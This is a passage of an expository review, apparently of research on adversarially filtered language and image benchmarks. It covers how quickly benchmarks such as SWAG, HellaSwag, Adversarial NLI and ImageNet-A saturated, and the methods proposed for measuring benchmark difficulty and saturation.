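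SQuAD 2.0 was hard for models at first, even without adversarial filtering. The best system in June 2018, which used ELMo, scored 66.3 F1, while people scored 89.5 and always abstaining would have scored 48.9. The same system scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD. Later in 2018, BERT scored 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0, which was 5.1 points above the previous best, so other systems had gained nearly 12 points since June. By May 2019, Nangia and Bowman wrote that models built on BERT came "extremely close to human performance".

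### Did the filtered benchmarks fall faster?

The table gives the best score in each benchmark's own paper, or at launch for GLUE.

| Benchmark | Published | Adversary | First score | Human score | Human baseline reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | March 2018 | Retrieval and word co-occurrence programs | 27.1% | None in the paper | No baseline; GPT-4 scored 96.3% in March 2023 |
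| SWAG | August 2018 | Small style classifiers | 59.2% | 88% | July 2019; within 2 points in October 2018 |
| DROP | March 2019 | BiDAF | 47.0 F1 | 96.4 F1 | Not by March 2023 (best 88.4) |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3% | 95.6% | March 2023, to within 0.3 points |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | Linear classifiers on RoBERTa's vectors | 79.1% | 94.0% | Not by January 2022 (best 91.2%) |
| Adversarial NLI | October 2019 | BERT-Large, then RoBERTa | 55.1% | None reported | No baseline |
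| GLUE | April 2018 | None | 70.0 | 87.1 | By early July 2019 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | None | 66.3 F1 | 89.5 F1 | Almost, by May 2019 |

As a group, the filtered benchmarks did not saturate faster than the unfiltered ones. Models came close to the human baseline on SWAG sooner than on any other benchmark in the table, but WinoGrande lasted at least 30 months and DROP at least 48. The two unfiltered benchmarks lasted roughly a year. Newer models may well have passed the DROP and WinoGrande baselines since the dates shown.

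This doesn't mean that filtering made benchmarks last longer. DROP, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and Adversarial NLI all came out after BERT, so their builders knew what a fine-tuned transformer could do and chose material that it couldn't handle. SWAG, GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 came out in the six months before BERT, too early for their builders to do this. DROP also lasted a long time in large part because it requires arithmetic.

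The size of the jumps gives slightly more support to the idea that filtered benchmarks are fragile. Five of the benchmarks have scores for both an ELMo system and BERT, so one can calculate how much of the gap between the ELMo system and people BERT closed:

| Benchmark | ELMo system | BERT | People | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59.2 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 94% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.3 | 83.1 | 89.5 | 72% |
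| GLUE | 66.5 | 80.2 | 87.1 | 67% |
| HellaSwag | 33.3 | 47.3 | 95.6 | 22% |
| DROP | 29.7 | 32.7 | 96.4 | 5% |

The ELMo score for GLUE comes from the SuperGLUE paper. The share would be 60% if the starting score were 70.0, which Nangia and Bowman give for the best system at launch.

Of the three benchmarks released before BERT, SWAG had the largest jump. BERT closed 94% of the gap to human performance on SWAG and about 70% on the other two. Most of the jump on SWAG therefore looks like the ordinary effect of BERT on a 2018 language benchmark. The remaining difference might be specific to SWAG, but the uncertainty in SWAG's human baseline is large enough to explain it.

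A weak adversary doesn't seem to be enough to produce a large jump. DROP was filtered against BiDAF, a far weaker model than BERT, yet BERT gained little on it. Among the filtered benchmarks, SWAG and HellaSwag had the most abrupt jumps. They are also the only two with machine-written wrong answers, since people wrote the questions and answers for the other four. A new model could gain on SWAG and HellaSwag by getting better at recognising generated text. This explanation fits the warning by Sakaguchi and colleagues about machine-written text, but it rests on two benchmarks from one team, and WNLI jumped 25 points without any generated answers.

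Eight benchmarks are too few to settle much. Only six have a human score, and two of those are unfiltered. Even if both unfiltered benchmarks had outlasted the other four, that would happen by chance one time in 15, because there are 15 ways to place two benchmarks in a ranking of six. The six also aren't independent, since the same few models, mainly BERT, RoBERTa and their relatives, set most of the early records.

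The human scores aren't comparable from one benchmark to the next. DROP's comes from the researchers who designed it, WinoGrande's from a vote of three crowd workers and GLUE's from a vote of five with minimal training. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) judges baselines of this kind unreliable, and some of them are based on only 100 questions per task. If GLUE's baseline had been the 93.7 that workers scored when they all agreed, XLNet would still have been five points short in July 2019, and GLUE would have appeared to saturate later.

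## Whether the difficulty belongs to the adversary or to the task

Suppose that two models, A and B, each answer 80% of 10,000 questions correctly, and a test maker keeps only the 2,000 questions that A missed. A now scores 0%. B's score depends on how many of its mistakes coincide with A's:

B's score = 1 − (questions that both models miss) / (questions that A misses)

If models A and B each answer 80% of a question set correctly, and the test maker keeps only the questions A misses, A scores 0% on the filtered test. B scores 80% if its errors are independent of A's, and 50% if it shares half of them. Either way, B looks far better than A, although they were equally accurate on the full set. Keeping B's misses instead would reverse the result.

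A filtered test can rank a worse model above a better one. In the table below, C is a weaker model whose errors are independent of A's. D makes half of A's mistakes and no others.

| Model | Score on all 10,000 questions | Errors shared with A | Score on the 2,000 that A missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2,000 | 0% |
| B, with independent errors | 80% | 400 | 80% |
| B, sharing half of A's errors | 80% | 1,000 | 50% |
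| C | 70% | 600 | 70% |
| D | 90% | 1,000 | 50% |

C beats D by 20 points on the filtered test, the same margin by which D beats C on the full set.

Models' errors overlap because some questions are hard for all of them. The larger the overlap, the less the difficulty depends on the choice of adversary. But faulty answer keys also cause shared errors, so researchers still need human answers for comparison.

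### One reading test with three adversaries

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) changed the adversary but kept the task the same. Crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages in the format of the original SQuAD. For each of three models trained on SQuAD (BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large), the team collected 12,000 questions that the model got wrong. A model's answer counted as wrong if its F1 overlap with the worker's answer was 40% or less.

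Some of the difficulty was specific to a single trained copy of each model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each adversary ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The original BERT had answered none of its questions exactly right, because the dataset kept only questions it got wrong. The new copies of BERT got 19.7% of those validation questions exactly right on average, compared with 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF on their own questions. They suggest using several models at once as the adversary, as Adversarial NLI had done in its later rounds.

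The next table gives F1 scores for models trained only on SQuAD. The human scores come from one randomly chosen worker per question.

| Tested | SQuAD | Questions against BiDAF | Questions against BERT | Questions against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

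Much of the difficulty is shared across models. BiDAF did even worse on the questions written against BERT and RoBERTa than on those written against BiDAF itself. BERT scored 31.6 points lower on the RoBERTa questions than on the BiDAF questions, although neither set was written against BERT.

The choice of adversary also changed which of BERT and RoBERTa scored higher. On the questions written against BiDAF, which targeted neither model, RoBERTa was 3.8 points ahead. Its lead grew to 7.6 points on the questions written against BERT, but it fell 2.2 points behind on those written against RoBERTa. These shifts of about four and six points are small compared with the drop that both models share.

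Human scores also fell as the adversary got stronger, but by only 4.8 points. The team had already discarded every question that none of three other workers could answer, or 12% of those written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. A stronger adversary therefore led to more faulty or ambiguous questions, but these explain only a small part of the models' much larger drop.

Bartolo and colleagues also asked whether questions collected against a weak model stay useful. The questions collected against BiDAF immediately lost most of their headroom as a test. After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on them, 4.4 points below people. On the questions collected against RoBERTa, the best model still scored 19.5 points below people.

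The BiDAF questions held up much better as training data. After training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 on the questions written against it. Training on 10,000 BiDAF questions instead raised this to 39.9, nearly the 41.0 it reached after training on questions written against RoBERTa. Apparently, much of what made questions hard for a 2019 model had also made them hard for a 2017 one. Some of the gain may come from learning how people write when trying to fool a machine, but the questions also differed in content. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions and only 8% of BiDAF questions.

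### Eighteen adversaries and four datasets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, made a similar comparison with AFLite, which deletes questions whose answers simple classifiers can predict from a model's vectors. They used each of 18 pretrained transformers, with between 45 million and 1.5 billion weights, in turn as the adversary, then tested all 18 on the questions that remained. They did this for SNLI, MultiNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning called Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

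When Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on SNLI, they filtered both the training and test questions. Phang and colleagues filtered only the evaluation questions, so any drop in the models' scores comes from the test itself. They also fine-tuned the tested models separately from the copies used for filtering.

In general, the stronger the adversary, the lower the scores. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI questions. After filtering with the strongest of the 18, a large DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%. The exceptions were the weakest models, whose scores rose slightly on three of the four datasets as the adversary got stronger. One possible reason is that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. AFLite deletes questions that the adversary answers correctly, so a strong adversary removes many of the questions that break those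 rules, which a weak one leaves in.

This broad fall in scores suggests that the difficulty is mostly shared across models, but faulty questions would produce the same pattern. Five workers had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI validation question, so Phang and colleagues could check how often the workers agreed. Agreement was high on the questions that AFLite deleted in its first round, whichever model was the adversary. On the questions that survived, agreement fell almost steadily as the adversary got stronger. This DeBERTa model already answers 91% of MultiNLI questions correctly, so filtering with it can't leave many clear ones.

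Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the surviving questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They pointed out that low agreement can reflect real differences in how people read a sentence. One could keep such questions, collect more labels for each, and score models on how well they predict the spread of human answers. Scoring models against a single official label makes the comparison depend on the most disputed cases.

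The results on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are better evidence of shared difficulty. Some of the questions that survived filtering were evidently hard but answerable, since most models still scored far above chance even after filtering with the strongest adversaries, and models that did well on the full test still tended to do better on the filtered one.

On all four datasets, a model's rank depended on the adversary. Rankings were least stable on SNLI and MultiNLI, where strong filters left the scores so close together that a few questions could move a model several places. On MultiNLI, for instance, all 18 models ended up between about 35% and 45%. Some instability is unavoidable when nearly all models score close to chance.

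When the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, nearly all tested models fell in rank, most by several places, except for the weakest, which could not fall further. Random reshuffling can't explain this, because it would have tended to raise models in the lower half, and none rose. Since the two copies had been fine-tuned separately, their shared weakness must come largely from pretraining.

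Phang and colleagues also tested their models on Adversarial NLI, whose questions people wrote to fool live models. They trained their models on SNLI and MultiNLI but not on Adversarial NLI. In the first round, written against BERT-Large, about half the models scored at chance and the stronger ones scored well above it. In the second and third rounds, written against RoBERTa-Large, only the largest DeBERTa models beat chance, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance.

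A score below chance suggests that the questions were selected to exploit a model's particular errors, since a model that found them too hard would guess and score about 33%. RoBERTa scored lower because workers had found questions that lead RoBERTa models to a particular wrong label. The RoBERTa model that Phang and colleagues tested had less training data than the original adversaries, yet it made many of the same mistakes. Most other models scored near chance on these rounds, so the questions were hard for them too but did not lower their scores further.

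The original Adversarial NLI results are evidence for the same conclusion, since RoBERTa's large lead over BERT in the first round almost disappeared in the two rounds where annotators wrote examples to fool RoBERTa.

Most of the 18 models in this study are closely related to BERT, and none is a large text generator like GPT-3. Any difficulties they all share may therefore reflect a weakness of BERT-like models.

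### Measuring difficulty for a family of models

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) defines difficulty relative to a family of models, V. The BERT family, for example, contains every model that fine-tuning BERT could produce.

They explain the idea with encryption. If someone encrypts a set of film reviews, the text still contains all the information about whether each reviewer liked the film. A model that can't break the code can no longer use it, so the dataset has become harder for that model without losing any information. V-usable information measures how much the family can actually extract:

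H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

X is the question and Y is the right answer. f[X](Y) is the probability that model f assigns to the right answer after reading the question, and f[∅](Y) is the probability it assigns when the input is empty. The first line measures uncertainty about the answer without the question, and the second measures the uncertainty left after reading it. The difference is the amount of information about the answer, in bits, that this family of models can get from the question. A larger difference means an easier dataset.

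The second line is the average loss on new questions, which is essentially the quantity that SWAG aimed to maximize for its adversary. In these terms, adversarial filtering removes information that one family can use, but another family may still be able to use what is left.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a version for single questions, pointwise V-information or PVI:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

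Here g′ is a model fine-tuned on the questions and g is one fine-tuned on empty inputs. Suppose an inference question has three equally common labels, so g gives the right one a probability of 1/3. If g′ gives it 0.9, the PVI is log₂ 0.9 − log₂ (1/3), or about 1.4 bits. If g′ gives it 0.1, the PVI is about −1.7 bits, because g gave the right label a higher probability without seeing the question.

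On SNLI, the PVI of individual questions correlated above 0.80 between four models, including BERT and GPT-2, and above 0.85 between copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed. Switching models therefore changed which questions were hard only a little more than retraining the same model did. This is strong evidence that mostly the same questions are hard for different models on an ordinary, unfiltered dataset, at least among small transformers of similar design.

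On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the correlation between different models' difficulty estimates was only 0.40 to 0.65. CoLA contains less usable information for these models, which makes the estimates noisier, and the correlation should approach zero for a dataset with none. This helps explain the unstable rankings that Phang and colleagues found, because a strong filter removes the questions with information the models can use, and their difficulty estimates are less correlated on the questions that remain.

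Some of the hardest CoLA questions had doubtful labels. For example, CoLA labels "Cynthia chewed" as ungrammatical, although many speakers would accept it. On SNLI, annotators also agreed less on questions with a low PVI.

The measure can also help locate artifacts. For BERT, the SNLI hypotheses alone provided 45% to 52% of the usable information, depending on the label. MultiNLI has the same task as SNLI but contains less information that BERT can use. Difficulty therefore depends on the particular questions as well as on the task and the model.

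### Images that ResNet-50 misclassified

Researchers have filtered image tests in the same way. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a related test, ImageNet-A, from photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, got wrong.

To build ImageNet-A, researchers downloaded images of 200 kinds of object and animal from public websites and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each image. They deleted an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often any one confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, could appear, and picked clear images by hand from what remained. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 filter cut 81,413 images to 8,925, the limit on confusions cut those to 1,452, and the researchers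 chose 80. The full dataset has 7,500 images.

Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The team estimated that people would score about 90% on ImageNet-A. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, and other networks did little better:

| Model | Score on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
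| ResNet-50 with about ten times the training data | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 with a newer building block (Res2Net) | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer for images | 28.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the images are also hard for models that had no part in the filtering, and that image classifiers share weaknesses. Even DeiT-base, which has a completely different design, scored more than 60 points below people. The team also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on four-fifths of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, but it still scored under 2%. Unlike SWAG, whose training questions contained patterns that models could learn, ImageNet-A apparently had none that ResNet-50 could learn from fine-tuning.

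Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers to see how scores on ImageNet-A vary with a model's general ability. They plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet-A against its accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The plot bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a point they call a "knee". Models below it score close to chance (0.5%). Among the most accurate models above it, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A.

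On unfiltered test sets, Taori and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which models lost less accuracy at first but better models closed the gap slowly. The position of the knee is hard to explain except by the choice of adversary. If the images were hard for reasons unrelated to ResNet-50, we would not expect scores to start rising sharply at exactly its level of ability.

Both groups can be right. The images were hard for every model weaker than ResNet-50 and partly hard for stronger models, though the stronger models' accuracy recovered quickly. Taori and colleagues compare this with BERT's rapid success on SWAG, and treat both as evidence that filtering can produce tests that are "only hard for a specific (existing) class of models". HellaSwag, which was hard for models weaker than BERT-Large but not for RoBERTa, fits the same pattern.

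However, weaker models don't always miss the questions that stronger models miss. Hendrycks and colleagues cite PIQA, a 2019 test of physical common sense, where the weaker GPT did not reliably miss the questions that BERT got wrong.

### Skills that a filter can remove

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that filtering can also remove the questions that test a skill the benchmark should cover, if the adversary already has that skill. Suppose a third of the questions on a reading test depend on understanding the word "not", and the adversary answers all of them correctly. The filter would remove them all, and a later model that ignored "not" would lose no points.

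Bartolo and colleagues' questions provide some evidence of this. In a sample of 100 questions written against BiDAF, 11 required comparing things in the passage, while the samples for BERT and RoBERTa had one and three, respectively. This is likely because both models were already better at comparisons, so workers had less success with such questions. As a result, the tests built with these stronger models contain very few questions that require comparison, an ordinary reading skill.

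Bowman and Dahl add that filtering rewards models that are "different without being better", like model C in the table at the start of this section. A developer could exploit this by pretraining a model only on text the adversary had not seen, so that its mistakes differ as much as possible from the adversary's.

Bowman and Dahl would rather test makers addressed the underlying problems directly, by covering the full range of skills, checking labels more carefully and using more questions. But a large unfiltered test is expensive when models are already good. Raising accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as raising it from 80% to 81%. Detecting the smaller gain takes about 12 times as many questions by the sampling-error formula used above for SWAG's human baseline, but Bowman and Dahl put it at about 100 times. They estimate that half a million inference questions with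 ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

This cost is a good practical argument for filtering, since questions that every model answers correctly don't help to compare models. Defenders of filtering can also reply that ordinary collection covers some skills poorly too. Bartolo and colleagues' adversarial questions required more paraphrasing, outside knowledge and reasoning across sentences than ordinary SQuAD questions did. But any skills that a filter has removed are still missing from the test. A test maker could restore them by reporting scores on filtered and unfiltered questions side by side.

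### Old failures and new models

Low scores on filtered tests are also easy to misunderstand. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that anyone can build a test on which a given model scores 0%, as long as the model makes some mistakes. The same is true of people, because a careful reader will sometimes disagree with the majority label and would score 0% on a test made up only of those cases. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability.

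That conclusion is right about the adversary's own score. Model A would score 0% on its misses whether it had missed 2,000 of the 10,000 questions or 20. The conclusion is slightly too strong for other models when people have answered the same questions. A model that scores 47% where people score 96%, as BERT did on HellaSwag, is failing at something people can do, though the score doesn't measure how common such questions are outside the test.

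Bowman found that researchers often cite scores on adversarially filtered benchmarks without mentioning how the questions were chosen. Talmor and colleagues, for example, cited Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models ignore negation. But Adversarial NLI collected only questions that its adversary models got wrong, so the low scores don't show how models handle negation in general.

Bowman also warns against citing the failures of old models as limits of new ones. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages, and the F1 score of the best system they tested fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a small version of XLNet scored 69 on the same altered passages, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also checked ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer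 2019, and five studied only BERT.

The risk is especially high for filtered benchmarks, because their examples are selected to make the adversary fail. A paper that cites the first scores on SWAG or HellaSwag as evidence of a limit of language models is reporting how well a filter worked against that year's models. Bowman argues that such claims damage researchers' credibility and leave people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

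Meta AI (2020), in an article on Adversarial NLI, draws a different lesson from the same rapid progress. Like the HellaSwag team, it wants benchmarks to change over time, with the best current models as adversaries. Updating the adversary solves the problem of old failures, but each new set of questions is still biased against the latest adversary. Phang and colleagues advise evaluating many models and never judging a test's difficulty by the adversary's own score.

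In a 2022 keynote, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman called adversarial collection "unfixably broken" for making benchmark test sets. He still recommended it for collecting training data, studying how models behave and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. Bowman and Dahl had proposed a similar comparison, a competition that measures how hard it is to find valid questions that fool each system. Meta AI likewise treats the difficulty of fooling a model as a measure of its understanding.

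This approach avoids the selection effect because each model faces questions written against it, and the score is how often workers fool it. In Bartolo and colleagues' study, workers fooled BiDAF in 59% of attempts, BERT in 47% and RoBERTa in 44%. Excluding questions that other people couldn't answer either lowers the rates to roughly 52%, 40% and 36%. The order stays the same and matches the models' order on ordinary SQuAD questions. The rates depend on how skilled and persistent the workers are, so they are a fair comparison only between models that the same group attacked under the same rules.

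## How benchmark lifetimes are measured

SWAG lasted eight weeks, eleven months or at least 21 months, depending on which event counts as its end.

| End point | First system to reach it | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| The single expert's 85% | BERT, 86.3% | 56 days |
| The vote of five workers, 88% | RoBERTa, 89.9% | About 11 months |
| 94%, the top of that vote's margin of error | None by June 2020 (best score 90.8%) | At least 21 months |

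All three end points compare models with people. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead defines saturation by whether the benchmark still separates the best models from each other. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant, because a better model may still pull ahead. The definition leaves out human performance because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models that have passed the human score can still differ from each other.

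In June 2020, the best system on SWAG led the second-best by 0.9 points, about three standard errors on 20,000 questions. SWAG could therefore still distinguish between its top two systems almost a year after a model had passed the human baseline.

Researchers have measured how benchmarks age in at least four ways. They use different data, and they can disagree about the same benchmark.

### Curves scaled to human performance

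Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, plotted the progress of several popular benchmarks on a common scale:

scaled score = (s − h) / (h − s₀)

"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" (2021) compares benchmarks by plotting (s − h) / (h − s₀) over time, where s is the best score so far, s₀ is the first reported score and h is the human baseline. Every curve starts at −1 and reaches zero when a model matches the human baseline. The paper concludes that models used to need decades to pass people on a benchmark and now routinely do it within a few years. It also reports that GLUE saturated within a year, although models took closer to 15 months to pass its human baseline.

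On this scale, SWAG starts at −1 with ESIM, reaches −0.06 with BERT and rises to +0.07 with RoBERTa. HellaSwag reaches −0.22 with RoBERTa and −0.006 with GPT-4, so it never crosses zero on its official leaderboard.

The method needs only three numbers per benchmark, but two of them, the first score and the human baseline, are fragile. The first score depends on which systems the benchmark's creators happened to test. If Zellers and colleagues had tested GPT, SWAG's curve would have started at 78.0%, and BERT would have scored −0.17 instead of −0.06. The human baseline matters even more, because SWAG's has such a wide margin of error that it is unclear whether any listed system crossed zero.

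Some human baselines are wrong in a more basic way. On NewsQA, a reading test whose answers are stretches of text from news articles, people match the official answer exactly only 46.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for RoBERTa. People understand the articles, but they probably mark slightly longer or shorter stretches than the answer key does, while a fine-tuned model learns where the key's answers tend to start and end.

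Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses a simpler scale, dividing each year's best score by the human baseline. This scale doesn't adjust for chance or for the maximum possible score. Random guessing on HellaSwag earns 26% of the human score. A perfect score is less than 105% of the human score on HellaSwag but 114% on SWAG.

Readers can also easily mistake scaled scores for raw ones. In the report, performance on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair bugs in real software, rises from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. But the report's timeline lists 76% and 77% for two leading models released in autumn 2025, so the figure near 100% is probably a percentage of the human baseline.

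### The shapes of leaderboard curves

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) tracks how the record score changed over time on each of 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks. The data come from Papers With Code, then the largest public collection of benchmark results. The paper doesn't use human scores because most benchmarks don't have them.

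Each new record gets a relative improvement:

r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first score)

The improvements on a benchmark add up to one, whatever the metric. Ott and colleagues then used a self-organising map, a small neural network, to group the record curves by shape. Some benchmarks have several metrics and therefore several curves.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
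| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| A plateau, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

"Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence" concluded that a large fraction of benchmarks quickly approached saturation and that bursts of progress were hard to foresee. The paper covers 3,765 benchmarks, but it sorted by progress curve only the 654 that had at least five entries spread over at least a year. About half of the 3,765 had results from fewer than three dates.

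Benchmarks that were solved within a few months and then dropped would tend to fail this requirement, as would those that nobody took up. The table therefore underrepresents both the shortest-lived benchmarks and the most neglected ones.

A curve's classification can also change later, because the formula treats the latest record as the end of the curve. In 2022, RoBERTa's jump made up 99% of the progress on HellaSwag's official leaderboard and a 0.4-point gain made up the rest, so the curve would have been classified as early gains followed by a plateau. GPT-4 added 9.7 points in March 2023, which reduced RoBERTa's share to 79% and made the curve look more like a plateau followed by a burst.

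Ott and colleagues acknowledge that a plateau may occur because models have reached the ceiling, the technology has stalled, or researchers have lost interest. A simpler possible cause is that the leaderboard is missing results. For example, UNICORN scored 93.9% on HellaSwag during the benchmark's plateau but never appeared on the leaderboard.

A check for records missing from Papers With Code used 365 randomly chosen papers that cited any of 20 benchmarks. Fourteen of them reported a new record. Scaling up that rate gives about 291 record-setting papers, of which Papers With Code included 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true coverage could be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Missing records make real progress look like a plateau, or make it appear later in the data, once somebody submits a result.

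### Questions that still separate strong models

Leaderboard curves use one number per model. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, used the answers to individual questions instead. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to judge exam questions. It models the chance that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly:

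p(θ) = γ + (1 − γ) × q

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

β is the question's difficulty and γ is the chance of getting it right by guessing. α is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. The useful quantity is the slope of the curve, since a steep slope means that a slightly better model is noticeably more likely to answer correctly:

slope = (1 − γ) × α × q × (1 − q)

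For a four-choice question with γ = 0.25 and α = 1, q is 0.5 and the slope is about 0.19 when the best model's ability equals the question's difficulty. If the model's ability is three units higher, q rises to 0.95 and the slope falls to 0.03. The slope is also 0.03 if its ability is three units lower. A question is therefore almost useless for comparing top models when nearly all of them get it right or nearly all get it wrong.

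According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a benchmark ages because its questions stay fixed while models improve beyond their difficulty. The easy questions stop being informative first, so the share of informative questions shrinks.

Vania and colleagues fitted one such model to 29 language datasets. They used 90 sets of answers, from 18 transformers related to BERT that were each saved at five stages of fine-tuning. For every question, they computed the slope at the ability of the strongest transformer, ALBERT-XXL, and compared datasets by the 75th percentile of these slopes.

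Quoref (a reading test), HellaSwag and MC-TACO (a test about the timing of events) were best at separating strong models. SNLI, MultiNLI and the small CommitmentBank were largely saturated. The slope, which measures this separation, was only weakly related to how far RoBERTa scored below humans. Across the 22 datasets with a human score, the correlation was 0.21, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few datasets. The human baseline is therefore a poor guide to whether a test can still rank models.

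HellaSwag did well even though RoBERTa had already used up most of its headroom, and later scores supported the result. Some of its apparent quality may still come from the filter. BERT-Large was both the adversary used for filtering and one of the 18 models, which widens the gap between it and the stronger models and could make the questions look more discriminating than they are. Vania and colleagues refitted their statistical model without the four strongest pretrained models. The slopes barely changed overall, with a correlation of 0.955, but HellaSwag was one of five datasets whose slopes changed noticeably.

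This method comes closest to measuring saturation in the strict sense, and it can flag a benchmark before its scores bunch together. However, it requires running every model on every question, and it assumes that a single ability explains performance on 29 different tests. A question with a faulty answer key can also look like a hard one. NewsQA ranked among the datasets with the hardest questions, but all the models missed the same questions, about 16% of the dataset, and some of these may have faulty keys. The result describes one group of models at one time, so it does not show when a benchmark will stop being useful.

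### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues wanted a measure that works from public leaderboards alone. They take the scores of the five best models, written as fractions from s₁ down to s₅, and the number of test questions n. They then compare the spread of the scores with its estimated uncertainty:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

If the top five scores are identical, R is zero and the index is 1. If the spread is several times the uncertainty, the index is close to 0. Akhtar and colleagues label values below 0.01 very low, those from 0.01 to 0.3 low, up to 0.7 moderate, up to 0.9 high, and the rest very high. These are five of their examples:

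| Benchmark | Questions | Spread of the top five | R | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99 | Very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | Low |

The top models scored about 99% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and about 79% on LiveBench. Akhtar and colleagues call LiveBench stagnant rather than solved, yet it has a higher saturation index than MATH-500. Their definition of saturation requires scores near the ceiling, but their index formula has no term for how close scores are to it. They treat the best score anyone has reached as the ceiling.

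The formula also differs from ordinary sampling error, which would divide by n instead of its square root. With the square root, a test of 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to keep a few enormous test sets from dominating the results. Other settings left the order of the benchmarks much the same, with rank correlations of about 0.9, but changed many of the labels. Only 18% of the benchmarks kept their label with the full number of questions, and 48% did with the top three models instead of the top five. MATH-500, for example, would drop from 0.92 (very high) to 0.14 (low).

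Models' scores can be close together even on a benchmark with a low index. Under the paper's rule, two models are statistically alike unless their scores differ by at least 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. Under the default setting, even the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam are statistically alike, although the paper describes that test as having strong discriminative power. The index is therefore better suited to ranking benchmarks than to judging each one on its own.

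### What 60 benchmarks had in common

Akhtar and colleagues computed the index for 60 text benchmarks, most of which they found in the reports that AI developers publish with their models. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. A team of 23 researchers also recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size and construction, to see which were associated with saturation.

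Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors in a regression on all the properties together. However, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than five years, and this trend with age alone was not statistically significant. The regression explains 88% of the variation in the index, which is suspiciously high for 60 benchmarks and so many properties, and may partly reflect noise.

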